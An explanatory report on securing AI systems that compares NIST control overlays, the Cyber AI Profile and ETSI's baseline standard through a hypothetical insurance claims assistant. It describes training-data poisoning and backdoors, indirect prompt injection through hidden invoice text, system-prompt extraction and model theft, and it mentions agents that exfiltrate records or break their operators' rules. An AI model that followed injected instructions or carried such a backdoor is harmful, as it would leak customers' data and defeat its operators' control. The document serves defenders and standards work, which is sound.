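# Best practices and benchmarks for securing AI systems: developers, service providers and users

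## What securing an AI system involves

AI security deals with attacks on an artificial intelligence system's training data, the model itself, the text that users enter, the tools the model can operate and the companies that supply the system's parts. Most of its methods, such as access control, logging and supplier vetting, come from ordinary computer security. Others address failures that occur only in software that learns. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the recognised European standards body ETSI, classifies AI security as a subset of cybersecurity.

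In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an insurer buys a claims assistant from a service provider, the software firm that built the assistant and keeps it running. The assistant uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The model belongs to a third company, its developer. Claims staff use the assistant to read documents that arrive by email, such as repair invoices, doctors' letters and police reports. It summarises them, looks up the policy in the insurer's database, writes notes into the claim file and can send a reply. The provider has also added a small free model, downloaded from a public repository, to read scanned pages.

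An attacker can target the text the developer trained the model on, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the prompts, the connections to the database and email, or any of the suppliers, including the unknown author of the free scanning model.

### The main attacks

Data poisoning starts before the insurer has bought anything. The attacker plants documents where the developer will collect training text, which for large models includes much of the public web, to make the finished model behave in ways the developer didn't intend. If the poisoning creates a backdoor, the model works normally until a trigger phrase appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough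 to create a backdoor at every size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. 100 documents were not enough. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

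The backdoor in those runs only made the model produce gibberish, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model today, so the runs don't show that a backdoor could make a commercial model approve fraudulent claims. But the same researchers also fine-tuned (trained further) a finished 8-billion-parameter chat model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data.

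Prompt injection requires no access to the model's training. The model receives the provider's standing instructions, called the system prompt, in the same block of text as whatever the user types, so well-chosen counter-instructions can make it ignore the provider's. In direct injection, the attacker types the counter-instructions. At the insurer, that would take someone with a login, such as a dishonest employee. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also lists a variant in which the attacker uses such text to make the model disclose the system prompt.

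An attacker doesn't need to log in to use indirect injection. For example, a claimant adds a line of white text on a white background to a repair invoice, telling the assistant to record the damage as verified. A clerk passes the invoice on, and the model processes the hidden line with the rest. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a CV with concealed text that tells a screening system to approve the candidate for interview. Indirect injection is probably the attack the insurer should worry about most, because its product is designed to read strangers' documents.

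The damage depends on which tools the assistant can use. If it could only write summaries, the claimant would gain a misleading summary. If it also had a database connection and an email account, the claimant could use the hidden line to make it retrieve other customers' records and email them out. David C advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

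Models also retain traces of their training data. By analysing a model's answers, an attacker can sometimes recover parts of that data or establish whether it included a particular person's record. This would matter to the insurer if the provider fine-tuned the model on old claim files, which hold diagnoses and bank details. A known defence, differential privacy, puts a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single record from the output. It reduces the model's accuracy, and NIST observes that organisations often choose loose limits.

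Theft of a model's weights hurts the developer first. Whoever copies the weight files can run the model without the developer's restrictions. An attacker can also work more slowly through ordinary access, submitting many queries and building a substitute model from the answers. According to NIST, the substitute cannot be an exact copy but can perform about as well, and it is often a step towards other attacks because the attacker can study it in private. Our claimant, for example, could test a hundred doctored invoices on it before sending one. Limits on queries help, though NIST warns that a motivated and well-funded attacker can get round them.

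The remaining risk is a compromised component, in this example the free scanning model. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which NCSC published with its US counterpart CISA and 21 other bodies, advise builders to treat third-party models and weight files as untrusted code, because loading one can let an outsider run programs on the machine. Even if a downloaded file is safe to load, the model may contain a backdoor that its maker trained into it.

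### Why a model differs from ordinary software

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, the visitor can type SQL that the database will run. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

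NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to a similar flaw, which is that the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. David C accepts the resemblance but argues that it misleads people about how to fix the problem. A language model receives a sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to give priority to its instructions or by labelling outside text as data. Filters for known phrases do less, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix the flaw. His argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof, but it is a good one, and it explains why so much of the advice is about limiting damage rather than preventing attacks.

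The model learned to read invoices from examples, so a reviewer can't look for a bad rule in source code. Testing covers only the inputs that testers think of, and Souly and colleagues point out that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor because it shows only when the trigger is present. ETSI says developers will probably discover poisoned data after training "if at all", so they have to document where public training data came from and how they obtained it.

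Models are hard to repair for the same reason. A programmer can fix a bug in payment software by changing the faulty lines and shipping a patch. A model's developers can retrain it, train it further or build filters around it, but none of these cleanly removes a specific fault. When Souly and colleagues continued training backdoored models on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly and at different speeds in different runs, and they had too few runs to say why. ETSI asks developers to provide patches "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they can't provide an update. It also recommends that they test a major update as if it were a new model.

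This applies to only part of the claims assistant. The login page, the database connection and the mail server are ordinary software with ordinary bugs, and an attacker may well find them easier to exploit.

### Parties and stages

Developers, service providers and users share the work of securing an AI system. The developer creates or adapts the model. The service provider builds it into a product, deploys it and keeps it running; ETSI's closest term for this role is "system operator". The users are the people who work with the product, here the claims staff, while the insurer itself is a customer. One organisation can hold several roles. A provider that fine-tunes the model also becomes a developer, and an insurer that installs the assistant on its own infrastructure takes on some of the operator's work.

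ETSI distinguishes two further groups. Data custodians control the permissions and integrity of data, as the insurer does for its claim files. "Affected entities" need not interact with the system. ETSI's definition covers those "not directly affected" by AI systems. This wording looks like a drafting slip because, read literally, it excludes the claimant whose payment is at stake. NCSC's guidelines start with just two roles, provider and user, but NCSC acknowledges that this division fits fewer and fewer systems as providers build on other companies' models and data.

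ETSI divides the life of an AI system into five stages. Design includes deciding whether to use AI at all and analysing likely threats. Development covers training, the supply chain, documentation and testing. At deployment, the operator explains the system and its limits to users. Maintenance consists of updates and monitoring, and end of life involves securely deleting the data and the model. Nine of ETSI's thirteen principles belong to design and development.

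NCSC's guidance has four stages, with no separate stage for disposal. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the American research organisation RAND, also has four, and includes controls for decommissioning under design and operation. It identifies what to protect at each stage: data and other inputs during design, training environments during development, weights and access points at deployment, and the running system after that. An attack at one stage can cause harm at a later one. For example, poisoning during development may affect someone else's product years later.

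### Neighbouring subjects

AI safety is broader than AI security, which assumes an attacker. If the assistant misreads a genuine invoice and a valid claim fails, that is a safety problem but not a security one. The two still overlap, and NCSC calls cyber security a necessary precondition for safety, privacy, fairness and reliability. If a stranger can steer the assistant, it is hard to vouch for any of its other properties.

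Using AI to attack or defend computers is also a different subject from securing AI, though governments often handle the two together. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes a US order of 2 June 2026 that directs federal agencies to strengthen AI-enabled cyber defences and to work with industry on secure deployment of AI. The order's policy statement (Federal Register, 2026) also includes a promise to protect American intellectual property from theft. If the insurer bought an AI product to screen its mail for fraud, it would be using AI for defence, while stopping a fraudster's hidden text from steering that product would be AI security.

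### Kinds of document and their force

Advice on all this comes in documents that look alike and differ a good deal in what they oblige anyone to do.

| Kind | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Government agencies, industry groups | Advice only |
| Control catalogue (a list of specific safeguards to choose from) | Public bodies such as NIST, some industry groups | Binding where a law, policy or contract requires it |
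| Standard | Standards bodies such as ETSI and ISO | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Certification scheme | A public authority or industry body sets the rules; auditors check | Usually voluntary, though buyers may insist on the certificate |
| Law | Legislatures | Binding, with penalties |
| Security benchmark | Mostly researchers and AI companies | None; scores influence buyers and developers |
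| Configuration benchmark | Product makers and non-profits such as the Center for Internet Security | None by itself; auditors and contracts may adopt it |

NCSC and its partners offer their guidelines "as is" and accept no liability for them, and NIST describes its list of attacks as voluntary guidelines. ETSI adopted its standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicts. That deadline binds only the standards bodies. The word "shall" in the text marks a requirement, but an insurer or software firm has to meet it only if it has chosen to follow the standard or promised a customer that it will. EU law can give a standard legal effect. Once the Official Journal of the EU cites a standard as harmonised, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the law in question.

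The two kinds of benchmark are very different. To run a security benchmark on the claims assistant, testers would send it a fixed set of malicious emails and count how many attacks succeeded. A configuration benchmark would list the settings the provider should switch on in the server that runs the assistant.

NIST's SP 800-53 is the best-known catalogue of security controls, and US federal agencies have to use it for their own systems. NIST is now writing overlays for it, which are selections of its controls adapted to particular kinds of AI system. The project is called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but until 20 October 2026 its title referred to "Securing AI Systems". The change follows an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump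 issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", though older documents keep their wording. For now the order defines the new term as the technologies covered by the existing statutory definition of AI, so a "super intelligence system" in a federal document may be a simple program that predicts late payments.

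The term "super intelligence" may spread beyond government. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the president's announcement that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details.

### Five views

People who work on AI security disagree about where to put the effort, partly because they have different attacks in mind. Some would extend organisations' existing computer security controls, because most of an AI system is ordinary software and auditors already know the catalogues of those controls. Others want a separate baseline for AI, a minimum set of requirements written for systems that learn, with each duty assigned to a party. An insurer could follow both approaches, but it would pay for the overlap. The two camps also disagree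 about how different a model is from ordinary software.

A third group distrusts either kind of paperwork and wants to measure security by attacking the system and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This approach is hard to reconcile with the view that designers should expect the model to be deceived and limit what it can do afterwards. If attackers can always find new wording, a good score against last year's attacks gives little assurance, and the provider would do better to remove the assistant's ability to send email, although that makes the assistant less useful to the insurer.

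The remaining view concerns the most capable models, whose weights foreign intelligence services might want to steal. Its supporters argue that these models need much stronger protection than a baseline meant for everyone. A developer can accept that and still test its models, follow a baseline and restrict the tools its models can use. But it has to divide money and attention among these measures, because protecting the weights does not stop attacks like the white text in the invoice.

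## The case for extending existing security controls to AI

The insurer's IT department probably already controls who can log in to which system, keeps logs and vets suppliers. Supporters of extending existing controls would adapt these measures to cover the claims assistant. NIST makes the fullest argument for this. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), both NIST staff members, expect that the controls AI systems need "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". They argue that many organisations know the SP 800-53 catalogue and may already run its controls, which are flexible enough to fit unusual systems. Auditors can also use a companion publication, SP 800-53A, which explains how to assess each control. Guidelines written for AI, by contrast, are often so general that two assessors could read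 them differently.

NIST's *Virtual Event* (2025), the invitation to the same webinar, assured organisations that they "don't have to start from scratch". NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* adds a technical reason: the security of an AI system depends heavily on the security of the computers it runs on. For example, a thief who breaks into the server where a developer stores its model weights can take them without prompting the model.

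Organisations that must use SP 800-53 would save the most by extending its controls to AI. They include US government contractors, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. These organisations already have trained staff, written procedures and auditors who know the catalogue. A small software firm with none of these would have to adopt the ordinary controls before the AI additions made much sense.

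### How a control overlay works

An overlay can add, change or remove controls in a baseline. It can also set values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to repeat a check. Any group may write an overlay, and NIST does not require organisations to use the ones it is preparing for AI.

Pillitteri and Vassilev illustrate the method with model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model. The organisation first describes how it uses AI and lists the threats to that use, then picks controls against each threat. The controls they suggest for model poisoning include least privilege, control over configuration changes, protection of stored data, integrity checks on software and supply chain controls. The organisation adapts these to its AI system and compares them with the controls it already has. This comparison matters because a control an organisation has adopted may not cover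 every part of its systems. The insurer's provider, for example, might guard its customer database closely but keep model files in a shared folder where any engineer can overwrite them.

Most of the suggested controls protect the model's files and the machines that hold them. They would do much less against the poisoning that Souly and colleagues studied, because the attacker never accesses the developer's machines. The suggested input validation and supply chain controls are relevant to that attack, but they are hard to apply when a developer collects text from much of the web.

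### What NIST adds for predictive AI

The most detailed sample so far is an annotated outline from NIST (2026). It covers predictive AI, meaning systems that learn from past data to forecast or classify. Its two examples are a system that uses sensor readings to predict when machinery will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants' CVs. NIST matched the attacks in its own taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls, then adapted the controls. It assumes the organisation already runs the moderate baseline, the catalogue's standard set of controls for systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic harm.

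Control RA-05 covers vulnerability scanning, and the catalogue leaves the frequency blank. For predictive AI, NIST specifies scanning at deployment, after any significant change to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses based on its own risk assessment. NIST's reason is that predictive systems give attackers different targets. They contain model files and specialised libraries that change often, and an organisation's usual scanning may not cover them. If the insurer retrained a fraud-prediction model overnight, it would scan again in the morning even though nobody had changed the server.

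AC-06 is least privilege, the rule that people and programs get only the access their tasks need. NIST keeps the rule unchanged and explains that in an AI system it covers training pipelines, the service that runs the finished model, monitoring programs and AI agents, as well as human users. NIST suggests that organisations consider giving each of these its own identity and limiting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. For example, a training pipeline has to write to the model file, but the service that runs the model only has to read it. If the two shared an account, anyone who broke into that service could replace the model.

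Both additions are sensible and small. The outline contains eleven sample controls, and NIST leaves the requirement itself unchanged in all of them. It fills in a blank for RA-05. For the other ten, it adds only to the "discussion", the explanatory text that accompanies a control, often with soft wording such as "consider". This fits the theory that AI needs largely the same controls as other software. It also weakens the claim that overlays are easy to audit, because an auditor can fail an organisation for missing a requirement but hardly for considering a suggestion and rejecting it.

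The head start is also smaller than it first appears, because six of the eleven samples lie outside the moderate baseline and an organisation that runs the baseline would still have to add them. NIST proposes almost 50 further controls for the predictive overlay, ranging from differential privacy to automatic voltage controls. All of them are already in the SP 800-53 catalogue, which suggests the catalogue is broad, though NIST has asked reviewers whether the overlay needs controls that the catalogue lacks.

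One of the samples shows how an old practice might fail if NIST applied it too broadly. Under SI-03(08), which covers detecting unauthorised commands, NIST advises checking incoming data for system-level commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. This may work for a model that reads temperatures from a sensor, but it would not work for the claims assistant, because the hidden instruction in the invoice is ordinary prose. NIST will need a different method when it writes the overlay for language models.

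### Five planned overlays

NIST plans to cover five use cases in four volumes, with an introductory volume on method.

| Volume | Use case | Examples or scope |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | CV screening, credit decisions, maintenance forecasts |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Staff who use a language model to summarise or analyse documents, on the organisation's own machines or a third party's |
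| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | Protecting models and related files during development |
| IR 8605D | Using a single agent | One system that plans and acts with limited human supervision |
| IR 8605D | Using several agents | Agents that coordinate their actions to reach a goal |

NIST's generative volume would cover the claims assistant when it summarises a police report, and the agent volume would cover it when it sends an email. Sending the email is the riskier task, but the agent volume comes last in NIST's planned order.

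The project is behind its original schedule. NIST (2025) released a concept paper on 14 August 2025 and planned to publish the first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it published the annotated outline instead. It then aimed to issue drafts of the introductory and predictive volumes by the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 and still listed no public draft on its page in early December. Organisations that want to follow the overlays now have a concept paper and eleven sample controls to work from.

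### The Cyber AI Profile

A second NIST project applies the same idea more generally. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 describes results that organisations should aim for under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) but lets them choose the controls. On 16 December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which adds advice on AI to this framework. *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* (Collins, 2025) reports that Barbara Cuthill, one of the profile's authors, hopes it will help organisations to "augment what they are already doing" in cybersecurity.

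NIST's preliminary draft Cyber AI Profile has three focus areas. "Secure" deals with protecting the components of AI systems, "Defend" with using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" with resisting attackers who use AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, each of the six functions has a table that breaks it into subcategories, with considerations for every focus area and a proposed priority from 1 to 3. An organisation with limited money can use the ratings to decide what to do first.

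Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, gives an example from the govern function. Under "Secure", NIST recommends making it a priority that the relevant teams understand which business outcomes rely on AI, can judge the AI's decisions and can respond to its errors. For the insurer, this would mean knowing which payments depend on the assistant's notes, having someone who can recognise a wrong note, and being able to process claims without the assistant. This is good management advice, but it includes no technical safeguards, which the insurer would have to find in SP 800-53 or another catalogue.

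The profile is voluntary for most organisations, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators, federal agencies and people suing after a breach could treat it as a measure of reasonable care. If they did, its vague passages would matter more. NIST deliberately avoided a narrow definition of AI and applies the profile to any system that uses AI capabilities, so a company may struggle to tell which of its products are in scope.

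NIST held a workshop on the draft on 14 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the main themes. Participants also discussed governance problems, how attackers might get into an AI system, and whether the profile would stay stable over time. They suggested guidance on specific risks and aids such as worked use cases. The wish for practical help is understandable, since one morning panel covered eight NIST projects on AI and cybersecurity (NIST, *Cyber AI Profile Workshop*, 2026), and a newcomer would have to work out how they fit together.

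Extending existing frameworks to AI may make them less stable. Organisations value established frameworks partly because they change slowly enough to build procedures on, and priority ratings for AI may need more frequent revision. NIST planned to publish the next draft of its Cyber AI Profile, the first full public one, during 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), which NIST published in August, still listed the profile as a draft.

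### Guidance for developers and smaller organisations

For developers, NIST extended its Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities. SP 800-218A adapts these practices to generative AI and to large general-purpose models that people could misuse to cause serious harm. It identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security, such as its weights, and describes good practices for protecting them. In its planned overlay for developers, NIST wants to match those practices to SP 800-53 controls. A developer that already has its ordinary systems assessed against those controls could then include model development in the same process.

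The Center for Internet Security has done something similar with its CIS Controls, a much shorter list than SP 800-53. In April 2026 it published companion guides that apply the controls to language models, agents and the connections between models and their tools. The guides may suit a small service provider that finds SP 800-53 too demanding.

### Incident response as a test

Incident response, the work of detecting, stopping and recovering from attacks, is a useful test of how far existing security practice applies to AI. Its procedures are old and well understood, and practitioners have begun to describe where AI makes them harder to apply. NIST first published its incident response guide, SP 800-61, in 2004. NIST (2025) organised the third revision, finished in April, around the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework. Earlier versions used a four-phase cycle that many responders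 will still recognise: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards.

Suppose a hidden instruction in a repair invoice makes an insurer's claims assistant email other customers' records to a stranger. The insurer's response team looks for a stolen password, an odd login or malware and finds none, because the assistant used its own account to do things it has permission to do. The team disconnects the assistant's server, but the assistant also has keys to the database and the mail service, and a task it started on another service may still be running. To find out what happened, the team gives the assistant the same invoice again, but the failure doesn't recur, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

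NIST heard about such problems at a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, and it published the findings that November as IR 8621. According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. They also warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several services, and that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI outputs vary. They wanted more detailed monitoring of agents' actions and ways to contain an agent by withdrawing its permissions and credentials. They also wanted contracts to require vendors to report incidents and supply evidence, because a model provider or cloud company may hold the records that the customer needs.

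MeriTalk quotes NIST's conclusion that response cycles made for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. It also reports that investigators want organisations to keep prompts, outputs and records of tool use, but these can contain sensitive information. Better logging will not solve this conflict. The insurer's logs, for example, would fill up with doctors' letters and bank details and become worth stealing.

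The workshop's speakers drew different lessons from these difficulties. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services says that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline". He sees the same planning cycle with new things to protect. But his list of preparations is long, and includes inventories of models, training data and agents' tools, prompt logs, and records of how a model normally behaves. Responders would also need plans for difficult choices, such as whether to stop an agent halfway through a task or return to an earlier version of the model.

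Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity thinks the cycle still applies, but that agents create one specific gap in each phase, so organisations need to change their existing plans but not start again. For example, investigators can't reconstruct an incident unless someone captured the necessary information before it happened. James Perry of CrowdStrike, another security company, goes further. He thinks traditional methods don't suit AI infrastructure that is short-lived and often keeps no logs, and he presented a draft framework for investigating it. All three companies sell security services, so these accounts are partly advertisements, and the abstracts contain no measurements. Saul and Lambros disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both would keep the cycle and change what responders do within it.

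Nelson (2026), a NIST computer scientist, was more cautious about new guidance and asked in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* which actual incidents would justify it. He distinguished cases where AI is the target from those where someone uses it to deceive people or do more work than they otherwise could. If a criminal writes a phishing email with AI and the victim uses no AI, it isn't obvious that the victim's response plan has to change much.

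NIST intends to update SP 800-61 and is considering splitting the new material. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended behaviour that causes harm. NIST had already separated the two at the workshop, in *AI Incident Management*. It may also revise its guides to log management and information sharing. It has set no deadlines.

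For attacks on AI systems, the findings in IR 8621 mostly support extending existing controls. Participants asked for versions of familiar remedies, such as logs, revocable credentials and contracts with suppliers. Responders already know how to cancel a stolen password, and cancelling an agent's keys is similar, though there are more of them to find. Part B is a less natural extension, because an agent that deletes the wrong files by mistake has no attacker behind it. Even there, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the three agencies drew on SP 800-61 for their October 2026 practices on agents that break their operators' rules without being instructed to.

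The findings more seriously weaken the claim that many organisations have already done much of the work. An insurer that runs the moderate baseline already has automated system monitoring, and an assessor may have approved it. If the monitoring covers logins and network traffic but doesn't record prompts, the approval may be correct, but the insurer will still miss the attack in the invoice. NIST's January outline extends the monitoring control, SI-04(02), to all activity associated with a deployed model, but only in the discussion text. If NIST moved that extension into the requirement, an assessor would have grounds to ask for records of prompts.

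## The case for a separate AI security baseline

Supporters of a separate baseline would write the requirements for AI first and let each organisation fit them to the controls it already has. ETSI justifies its standard by citing "distinct differences" between AI and traditional software, such as data poisoning, model obfuscation, indirect prompt injection and differences in how organisations manage data. The standard does not define model obfuscation, but the term probably refers to how hard it is to see why a model produced a given output. On this view, the insurer could pass every audit of its logins, servers and backups and still have a claims assistant that follows instructions hidden in white text in a repair invoice.

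The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gives the same examples in its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). It also argues that companies in the AI supply chain need to know which minimum requirements apply to them. An organisation applies a control catalogue to its own systems, but several companies built the claims assistant, and the insurer can't inspect the training data of a model it has never held. NCSC similarly argued in 2023 that users, including firms that build on someone else's model, typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks, so it wanted the makers of AI components to take responsibility for security further down the chain.

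ETSI's standard is also free and 16 pages long, so a small service provider could read it in an afternoon.

Those who want a separate baseline and those who would extend existing controls disagree less than it sounds. DSIT describes its AI code as an addendum to its code of practice for ordinary software, and many of the provisions that ETSI adopted from the AI code would suit any software. One of them requires companies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw. The case for a separate baseline therefore depends on the provisions that an ordinary security programme would lack.

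### From guidelines to a European standard

The text went through four versions in just over two years. NCSC, CISA and their partners published the original guidelines in November 2023. NCSC wrote them as a description of a well-run provider ("You know where your assets reside"), without numbered provisions or a distinction between requirements and recommendations. The guidelines already contained much of the later content, including checks on model files, controls on outside access and new tests after major updates. They mentioned disposal only briefly, in a passage about engineering shortcuts that create more work later.

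DSIT turned this advice into a draft code with 12 principles and consulted on it from 15 May to 9 August 2024. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported the plan to publish a voluntary code and then take it to ETSI. Opponents often said that no new standard was needed, or that the government should make the requirements compulsory at once. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

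Respondents were less happy with the draft's level of detail. Only 45% thought it was detailed enough to improve security, while 32% did not and the rest were unsure. DSIT incorrectly called the 45% a majority. It kept the code general to avoid being prescriptive, and commissioned the company Kainos to write a separate implementation guide with the missing detail.

The consultation led DSIT to change the code in several places. DSIT added a thirteenth principle on the end of a system's life, and a requirement that systems withstand attacks, which a few respondents had suggested. It also made releasing hashes, a kind of fingerprint for model files, a requirement rather than a recommendation. But it cut the testing provisions from four to two, because some respondents found them too prescriptive when there was no agreed international framework for red teaming.

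The cost of implementing the requirements remained unclear. Of the 65 organisations that answered, 62% expected financial or other effects, but very few supplied figures. DSIT, also without giving figures, replied that it believed a successful attack would cost more than good security.

DSIT chose ETSI for the next step because industry has a key role there and the process is usually fast. ETSI (2025) published the code as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, less than three months after the UK issued it. ETSI kept the provisions almost word for word, but added ongoing maintenance to the system operator's role and noted which parties could count as "providers" or "deployers" under the EU's AI Act. In its announcement, ETSI (2025) advertised 72 "trackable principles", which matches the number of provisions. It published a version of the implementation guide in May as TR 104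 128.

National standards bodies then voted on the text, in a procedure that ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and it became the European standard EN 304 223. The main change was to the status of 21 outside documents, including NCSC's guidelines, a framework from Cisco and a superseded 2022 draft from NIST. ETSI had listed them as necessary for applying the April specification, but the final standard lists them as useful and not required for conformance. This was sensible, since few companies could show that they had followed all 21, and some contain advice too general for anyone to comply with strictly.

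The vote did less to improve the wording. The apparent slip in the definition of "affected entities" carried over from the UK code into both ETSI versions. Estonia's edition of ETSI's standard took effect on 31 December 2025. The UK had promised to update its own code to match, but after ETSI had finished, Wired-Gov still described that update as coming soon. CEN-CENELEC is also drafting an AI cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, with a listed publication date of 12 January 2027.

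### The thirteen principles

Each provision uses "shall" for a requirement or "should" for a recommendation. DSIT expects anyone who wants to adhere to the code to meet at least all the "shall" provisions. Of the 72 provisions in the European standard, 49 contain "shall" (four also contain "should") and 23 contain only "should". In its implementation guide, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), ETSI also expects companies to follow recommendations unless they are inappropriate, for example because of the type of model.

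| Stage | Principles | "Shall" | "Should" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
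| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |

At the design stage, a company trains its staff in AI threats and records the problem the system is meant to solve, the risks and the planned safeguards. For a simple summarising tool, ETSI's guide suggests considering whether a small program made for that task could replace a language model. The system may have only the permissions it needs on other systems, so the insurer's provider would have to explain why the assistant can search the whole customer database. Developers also have to manage the risks of unused features, such as image processing in a model used only to read text. The provisions on human oversight are weaker, and four of the five are recommendations.

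Indirect prompt injection is one of ETSI's reasons for having a separate standard, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it by name. Data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about training data are the only AI-specific attacks listed for companies to consider in their threat analysis, though only as examples. Other provisions do apply to prompt injection. The rule on permissions would limit the damage from the white text in the invoice. ETSI also requires developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to pass the warning on to users. This is reasonable for a flaw that may never have a complete fix, although a claims clerk who had been warned still couldn't see the hidden text.

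During development, companies keep an inventory of models, data and other assets, control access to them and prepare for incidents. If a service provider uses a poorly documented component, it must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add safeguards and share the documentation with users. The insurer's provider would have to explain to the claims staff why it chose a scanning model by an unknown author. ETSI's guide suggests more practical steps, such as using only approved sources, scanning model files for hidden code and keeping approved copies in an internal store. Testing is compulsory before release and before deployment, but using independent testers is only recommended.

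At deployment, the operator tells users where their data goes, how to use the system, and how it might fail. It also has to tell them about security updates.

Maintenance is the only stage with more recommendations than requirements. Operators have to log "system and user actions", but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs. In 2023, NCSC had more explicitly asked providers to log inputs such as queries and prompts. DSIT amended its own provision after respondents found the phrase "inputs and outputs" confusing. The separate baseline therefore leaves open the same problem with prompt records as NIST's outline. To see the text the claims assistant had processed, an assessor would have to argue that an invoice attached to an email counts as a user action.

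### Provisions written for AI

Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers who use training data from public sources to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of each web page, and the date and time of collection. Suppose a researcher reports that someone planted 250 poisoned documents on a website for two weeks in March. A developer with these records can check whether it collected the affected pages during those weeks. Web pages change, so without the dates the developer could establish only that it had used the site at some point.

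A developer could use the records to find out whether it had a problem to investigate, though they would not prevent poisoning or remove a backdoor from a finished model. But the useful part is only a recommendation (a "should"). A developer might claim to meet the actual requirement with one sentence saying that it had collected text from the public web.

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components that they make available to others. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The provider downloads the weights, calculates their hash and compares it with the one the developer published. If the two hashes differ, the file is damaged or someone has replaced it.

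A matching hash doesn't show that the model is safe. If poisoned text gave the model a backdoor during training, the developer's published hash will still match the backdoored model. An attacker who can replace the file on a download page may also be able to replace the hash beside it. A digital signature would help with this, because only the holder of a secret key can produce one. NCSC suggested hashes, signatures or both in its guidelines, whereas the UK code and the European standard mention only hashes.

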